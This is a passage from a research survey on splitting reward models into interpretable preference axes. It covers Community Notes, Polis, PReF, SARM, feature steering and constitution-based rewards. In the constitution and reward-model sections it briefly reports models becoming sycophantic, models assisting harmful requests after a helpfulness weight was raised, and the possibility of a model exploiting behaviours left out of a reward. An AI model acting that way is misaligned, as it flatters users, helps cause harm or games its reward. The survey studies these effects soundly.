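These problems matter most when the match is weak. The population's reward had a cosine of at most 0.08 with any of the 11 concepts. That is above chance, but the cosine for "diversity" dropped to chance level when the other model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples or averaging the vectors from several models.

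### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, recovers an axis of disagreement. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X factors the rater-by-note table of ratings to decide which notes to show publicly. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the table now covers about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes, and X refits the model every hour.

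The core model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The constant μ sets the general level of the ratings. The intercept iᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and iₙ measures how helpful the note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single axis. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ.

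Under the core model, X publishes a note if its intercept iₙ is at least 0.40 (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026). X therefore estimates the disagreement mainly to remove it from the score.

Suppose 1,000 equally generous people rate two notes, and μ is 0.5. Of these people, 950 have a factor of 1 and 50 have a factor of −1.

- All 950 people on the larger side rate the partisan note helpful, and all 50 on the smaller side rate it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.95. A note factor of 0.5 explains the whole pattern, so its intercept is 0 and X doesn't publish it.
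- On each side, 92% of people rate the bridging note helpful and the rest rate it unhelpful. Its average rating is only 0.92, but its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.42, so X publishes it.

The real program also penalises large intercepts and factors, and the penalty is five times heavier on intercepts. When a shared viewpoint could explain the support for a note, the program therefore tends to fit that support with the factors rather than the intercept. *Needs More Ratings* points out that, as a result, another helpful rating from someone on the note's own side can even lower its intercept.

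### What the axis tracks

The axis that the Community Notes model finds is political, although the model has no information about anyone's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted the model to 133 million ratings. They estimated the politics of people whose posts had attracted notes by looking at which members of parliament those people followed.

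In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. Across 13 countries, a poster's position on the country's main political divide predicted the sign of the note's factor with an average AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. The axis sometimes combined left against right with other divides, such as attitudes towards elites in Japan and Brazil.

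A system that looks for agreement across this divide will leave many political posts without a public note. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X rated 6.9% of election notes helpful, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same period.

Andreou and Sirivianos (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026) tested whether one axis is enough by fitting models with different numbers of axes and measuring their typical error on held-out ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

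| Axes | Error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| None, only intercepts | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The model without axes already accounts for how generous each rater is and how helpful each note is, so it roughly corresponds to a population reward with no personal terms. Adding one axis reduces the squared error by a third. The comparable addition made no measurable difference on Community Alignment.

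Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. To check that the axis did more than separate topics, they excluded these notes and estimated each rater's position from eight other topics. They then placed the COVID-19 and Ukraine notes using half of their ratings and predicted the other half. Adding a second rater axis improved the predictions more than the first did, so it reflects a viewpoint that people carry from one topic to another. But it did not clearly match the second axis from the full data, so the label "institutional trust" is less certain than the existence of a second axis.

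They also shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two axes again. The second axis still accounted for half of the variation among the note factors, but it no longer improved predictions. Accounting for a large share of the variation is therefore poor evidence that an axis is real.

### Who counts as neutral

In the example with 1,000 raters, zero lay halfway between the two sides, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether that is the neutral point. Suppose we subtract the average factor, 0.9, from every rater's factor and add 0.9 times each note's factor to its intercept. The raters are now at 0.1 and −1.9, and every predicted rating stays the same. But the partisan note's intercept rises from 0 to 0.45 while the bridging note's stays at 0.42, so the partisan note now passes the threshold and ranks above the bridging note.

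Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that a shift like this can reverse the order of any two notes with different leanings. No method that uses only ratings can determine which note is better without deciding whose viewpoint is neutral. This ambiguity is in addition to the rotation ambiguity, and it exists even with a single axis.

In Community Notes, the penalties determine where the neutral point lies. Gamba and colleagues analysed a simplified model without noise, in which the penalty on raters' factors pulls the neutral point towards the average rater and the penalty on note intercepts pulls it back, so it ends up in between. If a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning, this model recovers the true quality only when the average rater is neutral.

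The population part in Reward Basis Decomposition depends on a similar choice, because the penalties keep it close to the average annotator. If most annotators lean the same way, the population's reward will too, so an auditor should not mistake it for an impartial standard.

### Polis

Polis, a program for public consultations, uses PCA to find disagreements. Taiwan's government used it in a debate about how to regulate Uber. Participants read short statements, many written by other participants, and vote to agree, disagree or pass. The votes form a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Polis runs PCA on the table, plots each participant on a map, and groups people who are close together.

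Centring removes each statement's average vote, so a statement that everyone supports has no effect on the map. Polis reports points of agreement separately, so participants see both where they agree and where they differ. Community Notes similarly separates a note's intercept from its factor, but it uses the intercept to decide whether to show the note.

Polis also avoids one of the main problems with principal components, having to name individual axes that may be mixtures. Rotating the map doesn't change the distances between people, and users can understand a group by reading the statements its members support more than others do.

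### Why ratings of notes reveal an axis

The datasets differ in how many judgments each person makes, how many people judge the same item, and how much people disagree about the items. The table's Community Notes figures come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti and are as of March 2025.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median judgments per person | 19 | 67 | 29 |
| People judging the same item | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Median of 26 |
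| What people judge | Answers from 21 language models | Answers meant to express diverse values | Notes, mostly on political posts |
| Gain from personal terms | None found | None found | Squared error falls by a third |

Having too few judgments per person can't be the main reason. The median rater in Community Notes has judged fewer items than the median annotator in Community Alignment. Each judgment in Community Alignment picks a favourite from several responses, which yields several pairs, but even the people with at least 200 pairs showed no gain. Too few judgments may still be a problem in PRISM, which Dong and colleagues consider too small for modelling individuals.

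Overlap is a better explanation. A note's position on the axis comes directly from the people who rated it. If people who usually disagree with each other give it opposite ratings, the program can place it without using its text. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, only about one cell in 11,700 of the table contains a rating, but each note still has 91 ratings on average. Both they and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti follow X in dropping notes with fewer than five ratings, a rule that would remove every comparison in PRISM.

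When annotators don't rate the same pairs, a method has to use the text to infer where each pair falls on the axes. Reward Basis Decomposition does this with embeddings from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. These embeddings may have lost the information about how people's preferences differ. Community Notes doesn't use embeddings, so it avoids this risk.

The items also have to divide people consistently. Dong and colleagues argue that personalization can help only if people disagree with each other and each person is consistent. They found that the five busiest annotators of Reddit summaries were not unanimous on 49% of the pairs, but the majority's choice still matched each annotator's own choice 81 to 87% of the time. A perfect personal model could therefore improve on the majority's choice by at most 13 to 19 percentage points, and inconsistent choices would reduce that further.

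They also cite evidence that people answer less consistently when they have no strong opinion or when the options are very similar. Both are probably common when people compare two chatbot answers about a recipe, and less common when someone rates a note that accuses a politician of lying. Political notes also repeatedly divide people along much the same line, so thousands of notes provide evidence about one axis. Tastes in chatbot answers may instead depend on many small differences, each of which affects few comparisons.

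To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could fit the Community Notes formula only to comparisons from the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people answered. The model would have one factor per person and one per pair of responses, and no embeddings. If the factors improve held-out predictions, the embeddings were probably failing to capture a real disagreement. If they don't, the responses probably don't divide people consistently enough, or ten people per prompt are too few.

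Even a clear axis from such a table would have to be linked to the text of responses, as in PReF, before it could score new ones.

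## Changing a model's behaviour through its reward axes

Once an axis can score new responses, a developer can change its weight and see whether a model's answers change as intended, but few experiments have done this. Luo and colleagues tested how well Decomposed Reward Models predict choices, Duan and colleagues trained language models on their non-negative reward as a whole, and Movva and colleagues edited preference labels rather than weights. A few studies have changed weights or internal features directly, and some also measured the side effects.

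### Four routes from a weight to an answer

| Route | What the editor controls | What can leak into other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses | The weights that rank finished responses | Qualities that occur together in the available responses |
| Guiding generation | The weights that favour some words over others as the model writes | The same, plus errors in scoring unfinished text |
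| Retraining | The reward that the model learns from | Anything else that raises the reward, in answers to every later prompt |
| Adjusting internal features | How active certain features are inside the model | Whatever else the model uses those features for |

Choosing between the model's responses is the safest method, because it leaves the model unchanged and can only return something the model would have written anyway. Retraining can produce answers that the original model would almost never write, but resetting an axis's weight afterwards doesn't undo the retraining.

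Increasing the weight on one axis can weaken another quality even if the axes are perfect. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is chosen. Brevity and warmth vary independently across responses, each following a bell curve. If the two qualities have equal weights, the chosen response is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on both. Tripling the weight on brevity raises its brevity to 1.68 but lowers its warmth to 0.56, because only one response can be chosen and the shortest is rarely the warmest. If shorter responses also tend to be colder, with a correlation of −0.5, the same change in weight lowers warmth from 0.88 standard deviations above the mean to 0.33 below it.

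### PReF

PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, covers every stage from a table of choices to personalised answers. It learns the axes in three steps.

1. Run SVD on the table of zeros and ones, as if it held the probabilities behind the choices, and keep the largest layers. This gives rough weights for each person and rough loadings for each pair of responses.
2. Train a neural network to predict those loadings from the text.
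3. Adjust the network and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

Step 3 has many local optima because it multiplies two sets of unknowns. When Shenfeld and colleagues initialized it with random values instead of the SVD, accuracy varied much more between runs, especially for new users.

For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the weights have to be fitted. This is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. To keep the number of questions small, the program asks about the pair of responses that it expects to learn most from. Let λ be the current estimate of the user's weights and φ the difference between two responses on each axis. The program keeps a matrix

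H = Σ σ′(λ · φ) φφᵀ + βI

where the sum covers the questions asked so far, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and β is the strength of the penalty. It then looks for a new pair with the largest φᵀH⁻¹φ. Suppose the user has answered two questions about pairs that differ by 2 in brevity and not at all in warmth, λ is still zero and β is 1. The slope is then ¼, so H has 3 on its diagonal for brevity and 1 for warmth. Another brevity question would score 4/3 and an equally large warmth question would score 4, so the program asks about warmth. In tests on simulated users, 15 questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

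Shenfeld and colleagues ran PCA on the responses' scores before GPT-4 named the axes, so the names describe principal components of the learned axes. These components are at right angles whether or not people's tastes are. Nobody tested the names on new responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues learned the axes for their human trial from 84 simulated users, because real annotators rarely judge the same pairs of responses. GPT-4o played each user by following two traits, such as "concise" and "polite", and every simulated user judged the same 100 pairs. The traits came from seven contrasts, including formal versus informal and confident versus uncertain.

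The trial itself had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each compared two answers to 30 prompts. The program used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's standard answer and the other was a personalised version. The personalised version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6%. Some volunteers almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent. (The published histogram of individual win rates covers only 25 people.)

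The interval excludes 50%, so the volunteers did prefer the personalised answers, but their weights may not be the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4o, so they had it revise its standard answer many times using random pairs of traits, then picked the revision that best matched the volunteer's weights. Every personalised answer was therefore a revision of the standard one, and people may prefer revised answers regardless of whose weights were used to pick them. Also showing each volunteer some revisions picked for somebody else would have tested this. The trial compared whole sets of weights, so it did not measure the effect of changing one axis, as a developer might.

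A simpler way to personalise answers is to let users describe what they want. On PRISM, answers written under participants' own instructions beat standard answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. The axes did better in this comparison, but language models played the users and judged the answers.

### Sparse features in the reward

SARM, the reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, makes it easier to change one axis at a time. It takes a language model's internal state at the end of a response and passes it through a sparse autoencoder. In the largest version, 192 of about 65,000 features are active for each response. The reward is

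r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where each z is a feature's activation and each w is a weight learned from preference data. If a feature is inactive, changing its weight has no effect on the response's reward. SparseRM lacks this property, since almost all of its inputs are nonzero.

To test an edit, the researchers found the feature whose activity was most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

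That second group combined bad responses to safety prompts with responses on every other subject, so an increase limited to a small part of it, such as needless refusals, could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment shows that one can steer the reward, but the researchers did not train a language model on the edited reward, so its effect on behaviour has not yet been tested.

Making the reward editable did not make it less accurate. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than any other reward model in the comparison, and replacing its trained autoencoder with a random layer lowered the score to 68.4. But some feature names are doubtful. GPT-4o labelled one feature "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include an ordinary offer to answer further questions. A developer who raised its weight to get more ethical answers might get polite closing remarks more often. Another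 feature, which is labelled as derogatory and offensive and lowers the reward, also activates on a mild joke about a bartender and some tourists.

### Sparse features inside the language model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, adjusted features inside the language model itself. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, keeps the language model and its sparse autoencoder fixed and trains a small adapter. At each step of the text, the adapter reads the internal state x at one layer and computes a change to every feature:

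a = Wx + b

v = sign(a) × max(|a| − τ, 0)

It then adds Dv to x, where D is the autoencoder's dictionary. A positive entry in v amplifies a feature and a negative one suppresses it. If a feature's entry in a is smaller than its threshold in τ, the feature does not change. The training process selects the changes that best fit a set of preferences, and people can then read those changes.

The adapter learned from pairs of responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. The training loss falls as the language model assigns a higher probability per word to the preferred response relative to the other. The reward model ArmoRM labelled the pairs, so the preferences do not come directly from people.

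To see which features mattered, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model read the feature descriptions and identify "style" features, such as those for punctuation and lists, and "alignment" features, such as those for honesty and safety. They then switched off the adapter's changes to one group or both. They also trained new adapters that could not change style features. The table shows the loss for two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, where lower means a better fit to the preferences.

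| Features the adapter changes | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All, with alignment features switched off afterwards | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All, with style features switched off afterwards | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All, with both groups switched off afterwards | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter, trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the training objective rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality. In the smaller model, switching off the style features removes 58% of the adapter's improvement, while switching off the alignment features removes 1%. In the larger model, the figures are 21% and 6%, which weakens the conclusion. It is weakened further because an adapter without access to style features still achieved 70% of the improvement in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. Training used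 style features when they were available, but the larger model could fit the preferences almost as well without them. The language model's sorting of the features also agreed only moderately with people's.

The side effects were severe. The table shows the share of school mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) and the win rate on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval).

| Model | Mathematics, 2B | Mathematics, 9B | Win rate, 2B | Win rate, 9B |
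|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5% | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| With the adapter | 7.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| With an adapter that can't change style features | 2.0% | 18.6% | 2.9% | 5.6% |

Blocking the style features restored only a small part of what the models had lost, and it made the smaller model even worse at mathematics. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that open-ended answers got so much worse because training had no penalty for moving away from the original model, which let the adapter push style features to extreme values. They suggest that mathematics suffered because the features that help to fit the preferences may be entangled with those the model needs for reasoning. The preference data alone can't explain the collapse in the larger model's mathematics score, because ordinary training with the same objective left it at 77.8%. Ferrao and colleagues present the method as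 a way to diagnose what preference training rewards, and it works better for that than for producing a usable chatbot.

### Naming the axes before fitting them

The methods described so far find axes first and then try to name them. Other researchers choose the names first, so that people know what they are editing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, in which 450 people made choices about moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, from which a program estimated their weights on ten named axes, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, some participants saw three of the program's inferences about their preferences. Some could remove an inference, and others could change its strength on a scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

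The program then looked for the weights θ that minimise

−(log-likelihood of the choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the profile implied by the person's edits. The larger μ is, the more the edits count relative to the choices. The table shows changes in accuracy on choices left out of the fit, in percentage points.

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named axes instead of random axes | +8.1 | +6.8 |
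| Adding edits that remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits that change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the gain came from having sensible axes. The edits usually added a little more, and they helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. Participants preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in every group, including the one where removing inferences about films did not improve accuracy. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that an edit has made the reward more accurate.

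Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted the same choices with ten principal components. The named axes predicted choices better than the components on moral dilemmas and about equally well on films. But participants edited only the named axes, so the experiments don't show whether people would edit them more successfully than axes that were found first and named afterwards, such as sparse features. No published experiment seems to have made that comparison. Neither experiment used chatbot answers, where named axes may do worse. The 15 named axes for such answers captured only 14.4% as much variation as 15 principal components did, compared with 47 to 58% for dilemmas, films and wines.

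### A reward built from a constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) changed models' answers by editing named reward axes and retraining the models. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude into 329 behaviours to score, such as overstating certainty. Their experiments used the 89 that varied most between responses or that they wanted to edit.

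Gaebler and colleagues worked with three language models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model scored a pool of responses on the 89 behaviours and ranked the same responses according to the constitution. The researchers fitted a linear reward to those rankings to get the starting weights. They then changed a few weights by hand, picked the response with the highest reward for each prompt, and trained each model on those responses.

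Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models' answers more conservative, and the opposite edit made them more liberal. The change carried over to seven groups of political topics not used in training, including abortion and guns. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful, but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. The weights on harm had not changed, so this is the same kind of leak as in the example with 16 responses.

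Changing the political weight had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weight made some models' answers more liberal. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions stayed broadly stable, although some of the trained models scored below the originals. These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that changing a weight can change behaviour as intended. The evidence is limited because a language model rated political lean and harm, and Gaebler and colleagues trained each version only once.

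Named axes can also expose an unwanted weight that could go unnoticed in an ordinary reward model. Rankings by Gemma 3, one of the three models, gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. To measure sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues compared the models' ratings of the same poem or argument when the user said they liked it and when the user said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy greatly reduced the difference.

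### Preferences that nobody thought to name

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) drew its list of named preferences from people's choices. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from LM Arena (then called Chatbot Arena) and asked why the user had preferred the winning response. GPT-4o's answers contained 4,469 different preferences. The researchers merged similar ones and dropped any group that appeared in less than 1% of the comparisons. This left 21 preferences, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

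More than 89% of the 4,469 preferences fall into the 21 groups. The paper describes this figure as the share of variation in preferences between individuals that the groups capture, but it does not measure differences between people, because the method does not estimate anyone's weights.

As a check, 50 people read some of the comparisons and selected likely reasons for someone else's choice from a list. They selected "other reason" in 8.35% of cases, which suggests that the groups are nearly complete. However, people may accept a plausible reason from a list that they would not have given themselves.

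To steer with these preferences, Vodrahalli and colleagues retrained two language models on the comparisons in one group at a time. Performance on the intended preference improved significantly for nearly 40% of the groups. Training on the "concise" group shortened answers by 60%. The developer controls which examples the model learns from, but not how much each preference counts. The model can also pick up anything else that the winning responses in a group have in common. The judge scored each preference on that preference's own criteria, which would not reveal these side effects.

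Methods that start from names can miss preferences. GPT-4o was instructed to give "stylistic" reasons, so it was less likely to report that a user wanted an answer to a dangerous request. The 1% threshold removed any group with fewer than about 183 comparisons, however serious the preference. None of the seven most common groups concerns refusals, although Movva and colleagues used sparse features to find a strong dislike of refusals in votes from the same website. For the constitution-based reward, Gaebler and colleagues dropped 240 of the 329 behaviours, mostly because those behaviours rarely distinguished the responses in the experiments. They also warn that a model could exploit a behaviour missing from the list.

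A missing axis can be useful. The list from the constitution includes discrimination but has no item for which gender benefits. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data about job recommendations so that stereotypical advice won more often. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and also applied it to film recommendations. Those trained with the constitution-based reward changed little, because it could not directly represent the stereotype. For the same reason, this reward would miss a legitimate preference that the list left out.

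A developer could combine the two approaches by using named axes as controls and running a sparse autoencoder on the variation those axes don't explain. If a feature found there predicts people's choices, the list of named axes is incomplete.

### An accurate label that doesn't predict choices

ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the pairs for Ferrao and colleagues, has 19 heads with names such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity". Developers train heads like these on ratings of the named qualities. The verbosity head scored the chosen response higher in only 39% of 800 pairs from HH. But in pairs from another dataset, where people had rated the two responses as clearly different in verbosity but similar in other ways, it scored the wordier response higher 95% of the time. The head measures wordiness well, but people choosing between ordinary answers often preferred the less wordy one or cared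 about something else.

An audit of an axis can use pairs that differ only in the named quality to test whether the label is right, and ordinary choices to measure how much people value that quality. An axis that scores low on ordinary choices may still have an accurate label, so an accurate label is no reason to give the axis a large positive weight.

Reward axes with different names also do not necessarily control different behaviours. The weight vectors of ArmoRM's heads are almost at right angles, but their scores on real responses are often correlated, at 0.94 for helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 for safety and honesty. Even on pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scored the more helpful response higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness head. A developer who raised the weight on safety would therefore also favour responses that score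 highly on honesty and helpfulness.

### Checks for an edit

An edit can change the reward as planned without changing behaviour, so its effect has to be measured on the text that the model writes. The test should use new topics and several weights, including a negative one. As the weight on brevity rises, answers should get steadily shorter, and a negative weight should make them longer. For a quality like warmth, people should compare answers from the edited and unedited models without knowing which is which. The test should also include two controls: changing a random axis by the same amount, to show how much any disturbance alters the text, and adding a plain instruction such as "be brief", to show whether using the axis has any advantage over prompting.

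The other axes, and abilities that no axis represents, should stay roughly the same. Ferrao and colleagues discovered the collapse in mathematics only because they tested for it separately. Some leakage is normal, so developers should decide in advance how much they will accept and use enough questions to detect that much. Gaebler and colleagues tested general knowledge with 200 questions. With that many, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six points, so the test could miss a drop of several points.

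Developers also need to know how a reward behaves at weights beyond those in the data. A reward that is linear in brevity keeps rising as answers get shorter, so at a high enough weight an empty answer scores highest, even though no annotator asked for one and the choices used to fit the axis may not have included any answer that short. Gaebler and colleagues tested infinite weights, which means picking the responses that score best on the edited behaviour and using the rest of the reward only to break ties. General abilities remained broadly stable, but they chose only from a fixed pool of a few sensible responses. They leave open what would happen if the model kept writing new responses to raise its reward, as it does in reinforcement learning. It is safer to raise a weight in small steps, read the answers at each one, and stop when another quality or ability starts to decline, even if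 the reward is still rising.
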